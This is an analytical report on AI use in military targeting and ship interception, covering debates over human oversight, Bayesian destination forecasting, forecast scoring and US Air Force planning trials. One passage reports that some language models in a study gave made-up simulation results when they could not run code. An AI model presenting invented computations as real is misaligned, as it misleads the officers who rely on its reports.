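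Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a hearing of a congressional human-rights commission on 16 September that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." According to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), she said the person who decides often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation. So more time alone wouldn't be enough for an officer who can see only the tool's summary. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said a compressed process makes it hard for anyone investigating later to tell whether a person exercised any real judgement before a strike.

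The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, has argued since 2019 that people must keep control and judgement where AI affects decisions with serious consequences for human life. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's page for its hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists the ICRC's 2025 submission to the United Nations among the documents for the record.

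Brianna Rosen, a former adviser at the US National Security Council, warns that machines now influence decisions before those decisions reach a person, according to the Wattan news agency's Arabic summary of a Newsweek analysis. Even a careful final review can't bring back an option that the software has already dropped.

The weakest step in the critics' argument is the inference that hasty checks lead to errors. An experienced officer may need only ten seconds to recognise a missile launcher in open desert, and an extra ten minutes might add nothing. How much haste matters depends on how often the tool is wrong and whether a person checking its output could spot the errors, and the critics have little public data on either.

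### Striking more targets and winning

Feldstein's second objection would stand even if officers checked every target perfectly. He told Newsweek that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). The systems generate as many potentially valuable targets as possible, but they don't address whether striking those targets will win the war.

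Events in the war partly support his view. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. In late November, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few oil tankers were risking the Strait of Hormuz. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, concludes that AI-aided air power failed. Cooper disagrees, partly because the two differ on what the objectives were. He says the United States achieved its military objectives in under forty days by degrading Iran's ability to project power abroad.

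The war's disappointing results don't prove that the software was bad. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely did what their makers had programmed them to do. *Iran is ending the dream of remote-controlled war*, a commentary from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, grants that AI has brought a major advance in speed and accuracy, and attributes the stalemate to physical obstacles such as dispersed drones and mobile launchers. But Feldstein's objection does undermine the use of 13,000 strikes as proof of success. Shanahan made the same point when he said that ten targets might be enough if they were the right ten. Similarly, a navy that uses AI to board twice as many ships may not have stopped any more weapons, because the smugglers may have switched to trucks.

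### Bounded tasks and tested limits

Cautious adopters think that supporters and critics both generalise too much:

1. A tool can be good at one task and poor at another, so its record on the first says little about the second.
2. Tests can show where it fails before anyone's life depends on it.
3. Trained operators who know those limits, and have the time and authority to reject an output, can catch many of the remaining errors.
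4. So armed forces should rely on a tool for the tasks it has passed, with a person verifying the result, and hold back elsewhere.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who work at CSET, the Georgetown centre that studied the 18th Airborne Corps, look beyond targeting to the supply of artillery ammunition and the planning of daily air sorties, which now takes 72 hours. They expect AI to do both faster and with fewer people "while maintaining quality and human judgement". Resupply suits software better than pursuit does, because an army can track its own trucks and count the shells in its depots, whereas a smuggler is trying not to be found. But the tools they propose don't exist yet, so the gains they expect are estimates.

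In The Cipher Brief's *If You Can Run a Spy, You Can Run AI*, former intelligence officers say they would treat a chatbot like a human informant and ask about its track record on "this specific type of task". Two of them once ran informants whose reports checked out for months before it emerged that the informants had been filling gaps with plausible guesses. A chatbot that has summarised a hundred shipping reports correctly may similarly have earned trust in its summaries, but not in its forecasts.

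The officers in this group put more weight on verification. Asked whether somebody should check every target in a large campaign, Shanahan replied, "Absolutely, positively, must be." He also wants second and third checks before anyone nominates a target, and thinks AI could help with them. Patricia Brennan, a serving Air Force lieutenant colonel who wrote The Washington Institute's analysis, argues that analysts must know when to question the machine's output. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who testified at the September hearing, called for special training for people who work with targeting and intelligence systems. He warned that small changes in a statistical system's inputs can produce very different results, so the results of a test under last month's conditions may not hold today.

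Members of this group disagree about when to test. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want evaluation teams, but they would also put new tools into command centres during real operations and learn from their use. Shanahan would prefer experiments and independent evaluation first, particularly before language models help to rank targets or develop courses of action. He isn't convinced that this happened before Iran. The difference matters more for interception than for ammunition supply, because an attack on the wrong boat is harder to put right than a late delivery of shells.

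Limits on what these tools are used for also have to hold after the tools have worked well. A commander whose software has been right about the last twenty ships will be tempted to use it on a convoy of lorries. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the most urgent problem is the spread of modern AI into many more settings than earlier, more bounded systems reached. Maven's growth from drone video to logistics and budgeting shows how quickly a narrow tool can take on other uses.

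The harder objection, which Chapa himself raises in the Wattan summary, is that the systems are meant to speed decisions up, while checking their output slows them down. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, agrees with the critics that Western armed forces can't keep their present form of oversight at machine speed, but wants them to redesign it. He wants allied governments to decide now which judgements must stay with people. In British practice, he explains, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser considers whether they should. The law might allow the navy to board the cargo ship even if that would wreck relations with the country whose flag it flies. If software gathers the evidence faster, staff could spend the hours saved on the policy judgement, provided they aren't given more ships to assess.

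### What they share and where they part

All three groups want a person to make the final decision to use force, and none denies that the tools are fast. They also sympathize with each other's concerns more than the slogans suggest. Feldstein wants AI to help people who stay in charge of targeting. Stanley told Congress that even the best computer vision is useless in a broken workflow.

Supporters and critics can both be right about errors. Suppose a staff drafts ten plans a day without AI, and two are bad. With AI, it drafts 100, of which five are bad. The error rate has fallen from 20% to 5%, but the number of bad plans has more than doubled. Whether the tool helps overall depends on how many of the 100 plans were worth having and how many of the bad ones people stop.

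Shanahan complains that people hold machines to a higher standard than humans, and says that only data can determine what the standard should be. He wants a comparison of people alone, machines alone and the two together. That data is missing for Iran, where Feldstein says any error rate is either classified or hasn't been worked out. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", regardless of whether a person or a machine made the decision.

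The dispute comes down to five points:

1. *Whether the forecasts are accurate.* Supporters say surprisingly little about this. Their best argument is that speed leaves less to forecast: in the 1990s, as the CNA commentary recalls, Osama bin Laden changed his plans before American missiles reached the camp where planners expected him. Predicting a ship's position an hour ahead is easier than predicting its port two days ahead. But somebody has to score the longer forecasts before anyone relies on them.
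2. *Whether the plans are sound.* Supporters point to exercises. Cautious adopters ask whether those exercises resembled the task at hand, including an enemy who reacts.
3. *Whether operators check.* Cooper and Hegseth say that humans decide, which doesn't tell us what those humans examined. Critics infer from the pace that they examined little. Records of what reviewers opened, and how often they said no, would be better evidence than either.
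4. *Whether their checks catch errors.* Lewis says that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up that kind of error. After an analyst stopped US forces from boarding a Chinese ship on a chatbot's false report, Townhall's *A False Intelligence Report Nearly Started a War With China* (2026) took the case as proof that human judgement is indispensable. A critic could equally ask why the error got so far.
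5. *Whether rules can secure the checks.* The Pentagon answers most questions by saying that it follows the law. Lyngaas found that the law makes commanders responsible for their decisions but sets no explicit limit on where they may use AI in choosing and striking targets. Critics want firmer requirements, and Summers wants governments to agree on them before the systems are fully in place. Gary Corn, once a deputy legal adviser to America's most senior military officer, described the present approach to Lyngaas as sprinting "as fast as we can with scissors".

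## Can the tools tell where a target will go?

The tools can usually tell where a merchant ship on an ordinary voyage will go. The best published models forecast such a ship's position ten hours ahead to within a few kilometres. But navies mostly want to intercept ships whose captains are trying to avoid them, and nearly all the public evidence on forecasting those ships' movements comes from simulations.

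### What each method assumes

Software can store, as rules, the expectations that staff draw from doctrine, such as that a vessel moving slowly near a fishing fleet is fishing. Rules don't require a history of the particular ship, which helps early in a conflict, and anyone can read and dispute them. But a captain who knows the rule can mislead the software by slowing down near a fishing fleet.

Where records exist, a tool can base its forecast on past movements. If 60 of the last 100 ships out of a harbour went to port A, the forecast for the next one starts at 60%. That assumes the next ship resembles the earlier ones, and that there were enough of them. With 60 out of 100, the true share probably lies between 50% and 70%. Three out of five would look the same on a screen that shows only "60%", but the true share could then be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

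An even simpler method extends the ship's present course and speed in a straight line. *NaviAIS* (2026), which tested forecasting models on traffic in busy waterways, found that such models' errors grow rapidly the further ahead they forecast, because lanes bend and ships react to others nearby. Learned trajectory models do better. These are neural networks that learn patterns from millions of past position reports, such as where ships turn for a strait. Their forecasts depend on future traffic resembling those reports, so they are weakest for places and manoeuvres that the reports rarely cover.

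Search theory suits a target that nobody can see. Searchers divide the sea into squares and give each one a probability. Whenever a report comes in or a search finds nothing, they revise the whole map using Bayes' rule, a formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. The method helped find the sunken American submarine Scorpion and the flight recorders of Air France 447. *Probabilistic Method for Optimizing Submarine Search and Rescue Strategy Under Environmental Uncertainty* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2025) applies it to a submersible that has lost power, by simulating many possible drifts and updating the map during the search. Such a submersible goes where the currents take it, whereas a fleeing ship can move into a square that the searchers have just ruled out.

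Pursuit-evasion games treat the chase as a contest in which the target reacts to its pursuers. The pursuers look for moves that work well whatever the target does. To set up the game, though, the pursuers have to assume how fast the target is, what it can see and what it wants, and the answer can be useless if the target's captain has an unexpected motive.

### One report, three ports

Suppose a ship may be bound for port A, B or C. Based on past voyages, the tool starts by giving A a 60% chance, B 30% and C 10%. Then a patrol aircraft reports the ship on a heading that best fits B.

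To use the report, the tool needs the report's likelihood for each destination, which is how often a ship bound for that port would produce such a report. Say the likelihoods are 0.2 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.1 for C. Multiplying each by that destination's starting probability gives 0.12, 0.21 and 0.01, which add up to 0.34. Dividing each result by 0.34 gives new probabilities of 35% for A, 62% for B and 3% for C, so the patrol should go to B.

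If there is a 50% chance that the report is too old to indicate the ship's present course, the tool should average the likelihoods for a current report and a stale one. A stale report would be equally likely to point to any of the three ports, so its likelihood is one third for each. For port A, the average of 0.2 and one third is about 0.27.

| Port | Before the report | Likelihood if fresh | Estimate if fresh | Likelihood if it may be stale | Estimate if it may be stale |
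|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.20 | 35% | 0.27 | 48% |
| B | 30% | 0.70 | 62% | 0.52 | 46% |
| C | 10% | 0.10 | 3% | 0.22 | 6% |

A becomes the most likely port again, but only narrowly. The switch happens once the chance that the report is out of date passes about 47%, so the choice of port depends on a judgement about the report's age that the final percentages don't show. The software can just as easily err in the other direction. If it counts the same report twice, it will put B at 85%.

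A search that finds nothing also changes the forecast. Suppose that, before any report came in, the patrol had waited off A when a ship bound there should have appeared, with an 80% chance of spotting it. If the patrol saw no ship, the probability of A would fall from 60% to 23%, and the probability of B would rise to 58%.

Deception changes how likely a report is under each destination. If the captain knows about the aircraft and would steer towards B while it watches, wherever he is really going, the report is equally likely under all three destinations, so the estimate should stay at 60%, 30% and 10%. A tool that doesn't allow for this will shift its estimate towards B, as the captain hoped.

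### A chatbot's guess and a computed probability

When a chatbot writes "62% for port B", it may have done this arithmetic, or it may only have produced the sort of number that analysts write in such sentences.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested how well language models update probabilities. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, so the models couldn't rely on anything they had read. Each model received the starting probabilities, the exact odds behind every measurement and the results so far, and had to say how likely each class was. When the models had to answer without working through the problem first, their answers drifted away from the correct probabilities after a few experiments. By the end, the probability they gave the right class was at least 30 percentage points lower than that given by an ideal reasoner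 that chose its own experiments. When newer models reasoned step by step, they came close to the exact answer, and their remaining mistakes were mostly in arithmetic.

The harder worlds had no exact formula, so they required a simulation. The models correctly identified this but had no way to run one, and some gave made-up simulation results. Once Gemini 2.5 Pro could execute code, it wrote a real simulation and matched the reference answer. Forecasting a ship's path across hundreds of map squares is the same kind of problem. An officer can't tell from the answer alone whether a simulation was real, but could find out from a log of the code that ran.

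Filbry and colleagues also asked models for the probabilities of related events. When they asked in separate chats, the answers broke the basic rules of probability in more than half of cases for almost every model and rule. Gemini's error rate fell to 10% when they asked within one conversation. Two watch officers who ask about the same ship in separate chats may get probabilities that can't both be right. Stronger models released since then may do better.

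Calculation still depends on judgement. In the three-port example the arithmetic is exact, but the 70% chance that a ship bound for B would produce such a report is an estimate. If a language model supplied that estimate, the result is partly the model's guess.

### How to score a forecast

Measuring reliability requires checking the stated probabilities as well as how often the top-ranked port was right. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out that forecasts of 55% and 95% make the same yes-or-no prediction but express very different confidence. The usual measure is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't) and averages the results. Lower scores are better. A 55% forecast that a ship will go to port A scores 0.20 if it does and 0.30 if it doesn't, while a 95% forecast scores almost 0 if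 it does and 0.90 if it doesn't. Forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25.

Good calibration isn't enough either. If 60% of ships go to A, a tool that gives every ship a 60% chance of going there is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the navy predict which ships will go. Its Brier score would be 0.24, and a tool that could distinguish the ships that go to A from those that don't would get a lower, better score.

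The Brier score, where lower is better, can hide a tool's failure to predict rare events, such as a smuggler's ship turning off its route. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a test with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who gets every rare event right but knows nothing about the coin flips scores about 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but does somewhat better on the coin flips scores about 0.1. A navy that cares about ships that turn off their routes should therefore score them separately. The paper recommends reporting calibration and a logarithmic score alongside the Brier score. The logarithmic score heavily penalizes a forecaster for calling an event nearly impossible if it then happens.

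The natural way to score a position forecast is to measure how far the ship is from its forecast position at a stated time ahead. Averaging over all times would hide poor day-ahead forecasts among easy one-hour ones. The largest errors matter too, because a patrol may find a ship 4 km from its forecast position but miss one 40 km away.

Forecasts of a target's movements are harder to score than weather forecasts because the interception can change the outcome. If a ship sees the patrol off port A and diverts to port B, a correct forecast of A is recorded as a miss. There may also be too few cases. Even a perfectly calibrated tool that gave 100 forecasts of 70% could easily be right from 61 to 79 times, and a navy that follows a dozen smugglers a year would need about eight years to collect that many forecasts. Testing on old voyages is quicker, but *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that tests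 on questions with known answers are prone to error because information about the outcome can leak into them.

### Merchant ships

Ships on international voyages have to broadcast their identity, position, course and speed through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), so researchers have years of tracks to learn from. *Hierarchical Two-Stage Framework for Environment-Aware Long-Horizon Vessel Trajectory Prediction* (Gnanavel, Sridharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on traffic off north-west Australia from January to August 2024 and tested on traffic from that October. The model used three hours of a ship's track, plus wind, waves and currents, to forecast the next ten hours. The forecast final position was 3.68 km off on average and within 5.56 km in 95% of cases, while a ship at 12 knots covers about 220 km in ten hours. With errors that small, a patrol that went to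 the forecast position would usually find the ship on radar.

In a harder test, Gnanavel and colleagues trained most of the model only on quiet waters and then tried it in the busiest ones. The average miss rose to 5.10 km, which is still accurate enough to be useful. The model gives a single track with no probabilities, which they call a significant limitation. Smugglers have good reason to make rare manoeuvres and to use waters with few observations, and the researchers warn that the model's performance may vary in both cases.

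Forecast errors grow quickly with time. *SKETCH* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the tracks of container ships, and its model's error was about 50 times as large over twelve hours as over one. The model first predicts the next important point on the route, such as a port or a strait, and then draws a track towards it. It picked the right point about 95% of the time. When the researchers deliberately gave it a wrong point, the track was less accurate than when they gave it none. A captain who pretends to head for a different port could therefore mislead this kind of forecast more than one who gives no clue.

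Gan and colleagues also tested several models on a public dataset that none of them had been trained on. Their own model's error rose by about half, while the error of an older model, which was already much higher, nearly quadrupled. A navy therefore can't assume that a tool tested in home waters will work elsewhere.

Predicting the destination port is closer to what the three-port example requires. *WAY* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) used five years of voyages by 5,103 tankers, container ships and bulk carriers to train and test a model that chooses among 3,243 ports. The model was right 80% of the time overall, rising from 72% in the first quarter of a voyage to 87% in the last, which is impressive for so many ports. But it reached only 52% on a score that gives every port equal weight, however few ships go there, because it is much better at predicting busy ports than obscure ones.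 The researchers also split the voyages by destination rather than by ship, so a ship on a regular run could appear in both the training data and the test.

The model's inputs include the arrival time that the crew enters. Even honest crews' entries were off by an average of 4.26 days, and a dishonest captain could enter a false time or switch off the transmitter.

These results should apply reasonably well to a navy following routine traffic, and to noticing when a ship leaves its expected route. They provide very little evidence about how well the models predict smugglers' movements. If one voyage in a thousand is a smuggling run, a model could get every one of them wrong and its overall accuracy would fall by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

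### Language models as forecasters

Language models have become very good at forecasting public events. In December 2025, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found them much worse calibrated than superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

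Good Judgment, the superforecasters' own company, disputes the July result in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human scores date from 2024, when the forecasters worked largely alone, and that few of the questions resemble the sparse-data problems its clients bring. It also suspects that the AI systems rely on the prediction-market prices they can see, since an earlier model's forecasts matched those prices almost perfectly. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark had reliably beaten the price it was given, and that 442 had done worse. The superforecasters didn't meet this demanding standard either. But the forecasting company FutureSearch has made 6% since June by betting where its AI disagreed with the market, which is some evidence that AI can improve on market prices.

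*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) compared language models with a calibrated outside forecast on 4,974 questions. The best single model had a Brier score of 0.095, where lower is better, against 0.076 for the outside forecast. Combining the two kinds of forecast lowered the score to 0.073. No market sets a price on where a smuggler will land, but a navy with a good trajectory model might similarly improve its forecasts a little by adding a language model that reads port notices and news. Its forecasts might get worse if it relied on the language model alone.

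To plan an interception, the officer also needs to know where the ship will go if the patrol waits off port A, which may differ from where it would go otherwise. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test from about a year earlier in which AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions. The experts consulted for the piece expect gradual improvement, but thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on these questions.

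### Targets that react

A forecast can stop working if the target learns how the navy uses it. Suppose the patrol always waits at the port with the highest probability, which is A at 60%. It will be at the right port 60% of the time if the captain doesn't know this, but if he does, he will go to B or C and the patrol will never meet him. A patrol that chose among the three ports at random, with equal chances, would be at the right one a third of the time, even if he knew how it chose.

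Research on pursuit-evasion games looks for similar guarantees in more realistic chases. In *R2PS* (2025), guards pursue an intruder they saw once and then lost. They keep a list of every place the intruder could have reached since, and can choose the move that limits how long the chase could last. The underlying method is provably optimal when both sides see everything. When the intruder stays out of sight, the list grows, and the guards do better if they also consider how likely each position is.

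Some simulated pursuers use much simpler forecasts. *OGR-MARL* (2026) describes uncrewed boats chasing another boat through a port. When they lose sight of it, their software assumes it has kept its last known speed and heading, and lowers its confidence in that forecast with each time step. Lowering the confidence is sensible, but if the target turns as soon as it is out of view, the forecast will still follow the old heading.

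Chinese researchers have published some of the most striking figures, all from simulations. In August 2026, a team led by Sun Shengzhi of the China Coast Guard Academy tested an AI system that estimates what nearby vessels intend, according to Marine Insight's *Chinese AI System Cuts Simulated Coastguard Weapons-Use Risk From 0.3% To Zero*. In the simulation, a coastguard ship faced four to six foreign vessels that were watching and harassing Chinese fishing boats. The AI identified the vessels' intentions correctly 89.6% of the time, compared with 68.5% for the existing rule-based system. This is the closest thing to a public comparison of fixed, doctrine-like rules with a newer method.

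In one run, the system gave a 72% chance that a vessel was passing through. After three vessels formed a wedge and approached from different directions, it changed its assessment to a 68% chance of coordinated probing. It also held its position when fishing boats moved away, possibly as a distraction. But the designers of a simulation decide what each vessel intends and how its movements show that intention, and a real captain can invent a ruse they never thought of.

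In August 2025, the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute published a study of an anti-submarine system that combines sonar buoys, underwater microphones and measurements of temperature and salinity. The system located the target in about 95% of computer simulations, according to DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025), and the researchers say it can cope with zigzags and decoys. Chen's *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%* reported the result as a one-in-twenty chance of escape. The 95% figure measures how often the system found the submarine, not how well it forecast where the submarine would go, although a good forecast helps searchers decide where to drop their buoys. Paul Schmitt, a naval warfare expert affiliated with the US Naval War College, told DW that a fully networked system of this kind seems optimistic, because the underwater environment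 is so complex and submarine designers keep responding to new detection methods.

No armed force appears to have published accuracy figures for the movement forecasts it uses in operations. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a list of a navy's misses would show smugglers which routes and tricks work.

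## Are the plans they generate sound?

Armed forces have published more about the quality of these tools' plans than of their forecasts. The best-known figures come from a 2025 US Air Force trial, in which 97% of the best tool's plans counted as viable, compared with 48% of the human staff's. The trial is good evidence that well-prepared software can out-plan a hurried staff on unfamiliar problems, but much weaker evidence about how well it can plan to catch a smuggler.

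### The Air Force's trials

The Air Force calls the series the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each trial, software teams spend about two weeks in Las Vegas writing tools for one part of the planning. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, advise the teams and try out the tools.

DASH-1, an experiment in April 2025, covered an early step in planning, which is to work out which actions are possible, permissible and desirable towards something on the battlefield, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. American and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario without the new tools, then used them in another that was "similar but not identical", according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making*. In the official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming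 for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), Colonel Christopher Cannon, who then headed the programme, said that average decision time fell sevenfold, that the software generated three times as many valid solutions, and that its errors were "on par with human error".

The run with the tools came second, so practice may explain some of the improvement, though hardly all of it. If Cannon meant that the error rates were equal, three times as many valid solutions came with about three times as many wrong ones.

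The DASH-2 wargame in July 2025 was about choosing the best available weapon for an already identified target. Major General Robert Claude said that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that this is 400 times as fast per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, Cannon's successor, put the speed-up at sixteenfold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), so the two officers presumably measured different things. Either way, the gain is large if we leave out the time people need to read the plans.

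Official descriptions of the plans' quality also differed. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Claude said that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that the errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of the software proposing a weapon with an infrared sensor for use in cloudy weather. An officer who didn't know how that sensor worked could easily miss the mistake.

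Both descriptions can be true if the staff also made many mistakes, which wouldn't be surprising. The battle managers had to choose among Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and their own aircraft. One told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' systems.

In DASH-2, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. One company's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time, and by one estimate a single fix would have raised this to more than 90%. If a tool offers three options and each has a 70% chance of being valid, there is a 97% chance that at least one is, which could be enough for a commander who needs only one good plan. But there is only a 34% chance that all three are valid, so somebody still has to tell the good ones from the bad. These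 calculations also assume that errors are independent. If the software has overlooked the clouds, every option that relies on an infrared sensor will fail.

In September 2025, DASH-3 was the first to test complete courses of action. A plan for a bomber, for instance, had to include its route, its supporting aircraft and the timing of both. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain had an hour to solve problems that ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the tools generated courses of action in less than a minute and that the best tool achieved "97% viability and tactical validity". The human staff typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met the same standard.

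In May 2026 the Air Force linked the three tasks in a follow-up called MASH. One company's tool recommended what to do about a target, another's matched weapons or other capabilities to the recommended actions, and a third's added supporting forces to make a full plan. This is a more realistic test, because a bad recommendation from the first tool can spoil the output of the other two. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that data analysis was "ongoing" and that early trends resembled the previous successes. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that his team could complete five or six tasks in the time that one had taken a week earlier, though practice may explain some of that gain. Henley's official account, *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, mentions a "remarkable increase" in the volume and quality of plans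 during the second week but gives no numbers.

The Air Force doesn't appear to have published final results for MASH. It held another DASH in July 2026, with scenarios in which the rules for using force changed during the run, according to a caption in Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (U.S. Air Force, 2026). Software tracked each trial in real time, so the organisers have data, but the article gives no figures for accuracy or viability. The most detailed public scores are therefore still those from DASH-3, which are more than a year old.

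### What the 97% measures

Seven teams took part in DASH-3, and the 97% was the best team's score. A score picked because it was the highest tends to overstate how reliable the tool is. If seven equally good tools each produced sound plans 90% of the time, and assessors scored 30 plans from each, the highest score would average about 97% by luck alone. Luck can't explain the winner's 49-point lead over the staff, but the winner might well do worse in a second trial. The official account doesn't give the number of plans scored or the other teams' results.

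Ohlund himself gave most of the other caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately took the operators "outside of their comfort zone" and put them under stress. Most had trained for air operations but faced problems that also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare capabilities. The operators also had to use unclassified approximations instead of the real performance data they were used to.

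The data was new to the software as well as to the people, and both received the same briefing of about 20 pages. People forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure, while the best tools retained all of it. That advantage would carry over to a real command post, where staff also get tired and overloaded. But a naval staff that intercepts ships every month would probably do better than 48% at planning the next interception.

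The winning company had also prepared the briefing for its software by putting all the data into a consistent format, adjusting the spreadsheets and converting the written passages into a form the tool could use. A navy could reasonably do the same with its doctrine and the specifications of its patrol boats, but not with live intelligence, because a report that the cargo ship has changed its name may arrive at three in the morning, misspelt and in another language.

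Weather is a particular gap, because Claude's example of a subtle error in DASH-2 involved clouds. The DASH-3 simulation couldn't fully include weather, so people added its effects by hand, such as a closed airfield or a delay. A tool can respond correctly to the news that an airfield has closed and still propose an infrared sensor under thick cloud. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations during the trial, which is encouraging, but the infrared sensor mistake happened because the software failed to account for the weather, which didn't require an invented fact.

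Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps the Air Force lists for developing an executable plan. If software did each step correctly 97% of the time, and its errors were independent, 67% of plans would get through all 13 steps without an error. People would catch some of the errors. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

The published figures for DASH-3 compare the software's plans with those of people working by hand. It would be more useful for a commander to know how often a staff using the tool produces a sound plan. Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist, expects people and machines together to outperform either alone. She told the Dayton Daily News (*Air Force advances AI tools*) that the tools are "not perfect" but that operators would love to have them tomorrow. One operator, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some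 of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a starting point, so some plans counted as viable may still have needed work.

### Who decides that a plan is viable?

The official account of DASH-3 doesn't identify the people who judged the plans' viability or state whether they knew which plans came from software. Assessors who know may overrate a tool they helped to build or underrate one they distrust. In MASH, the operators also served as "expert evaluators", and the developers sat directly behind them. That arrangement is useful for improving software quickly, but it is poorly suited to impartial scoring.

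The US Army once ran a better-controlled test of an older tool. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes CADET, which turned a commander's outline of an operation into a timetable of up to 500 detailed actions. Nine officers, mostly colonels and lieutenant colonels, graded plans for five scenarios without being told how they were made. The researchers added spelling mistakes and inconsistent abbreviations to copies of the software's plans to make them look handmade.

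On a ten-point scale, CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the human plans 4.4. A 5 meant typical Army quality, so the officers rated both as slightly below average. Each officer assessed four plans, for at most 36 assessments, and the grades varied so widely that the test could have missed a real difference of a point in either direction. The officers also disagreed sharply about the same plan. Some marked CADET's plans down for their detail, apparently because they thought a human staff had wasted time on it. A different panel might have reversed the ranking, and a viability score could also depend on who assigns it.

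A plan can be bad even if every assessor agrees that it is viable. It could station all the navy's patrol vessels off the northern port, each with enough fuel and a boarding team, and leave the other two ports open. A viable plan can also be unlawful, for example if it has the navy board the ship in another country's waters without permission. Ohlund said the tools in DASH-3 took into account risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and the route, but he didn't mention the law.

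The law is one of the few parts of doctrine on which researchers have tested many language models. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and Zhang (2026) tested 21 commercial models with 519 questions based on the law of war, the rules of engagement and the Pentagon's ethics regulation. They measured accuracy and refusal rates, and found "critical gaps". A planning tool has a harder task than answering questions about a rule, because it has to identify the rule that applies when the request is only to find the fastest way to stop a ship.

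### Plans written by language models

The Air Force hasn't named the companies in DASH, so outsiders can't tell how far the results apply to tools built on a language model. Academic researchers name the models they test, but they use simpler or invented situations.

COA-GPT, the US Army's early planner, is now mainly of historical interest because it ran on GPT-4 Turbo. Goecks and Waytowich had each version write five plans, then ran every plan ten times in a StarCraft II battle. Working from text alone and without human comments, it outscored earlier AI systems on average, including one that had needed 112,000 practice battles. After human comments, its best version scored 3.4% less than a human expert. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) repeats advice from earlier research to use language models in military decision support only as aids to human operators, and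 this result fits that advice.

However, COA-GPT lost more of its own units than the other methods did. The human expert lost the fewest and destroyed the most enemy units, partly because the expert could change orders throughout the battle, while COA-GPT gave each unit a single order at the start. The scoring also gave losses too little weight. A unit earned ten points for crossing a bridge and ten for destroying an enemy unit, and losing the unit subtracted ten. A unit that did both and was then destroyed still added ten points to the total, though no commander would accept the deaths of a crew on that basis. A high score against a scripted enemy also doesn't show that the plan would work against one that adapts.

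*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent test. It covers mission analysis, the step in which a staff reads everything and defines the problem before anyone proposes a course of action. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, which makes the planning tool Donovan. They gave 20 language models ten to twelve documents about each of ten invented crises and asked for a brief of up to 3,000 words on each crisis. Another language model then marked the briefs against a checklist of 1,257 items that experts had written.

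The best model got 62% of the items right. Across the main group of 16 models, briefs included 58% of the required points that a single document stated outright, 49% of those the model had to assemble from several documents, and 33% of those it had to infer. In one case, the documents listed seven partner governments, but the brief included only the phrase "willing regional partners". The phrase is accurate, but staff working from the brief wouldn't know whose ports they could use.

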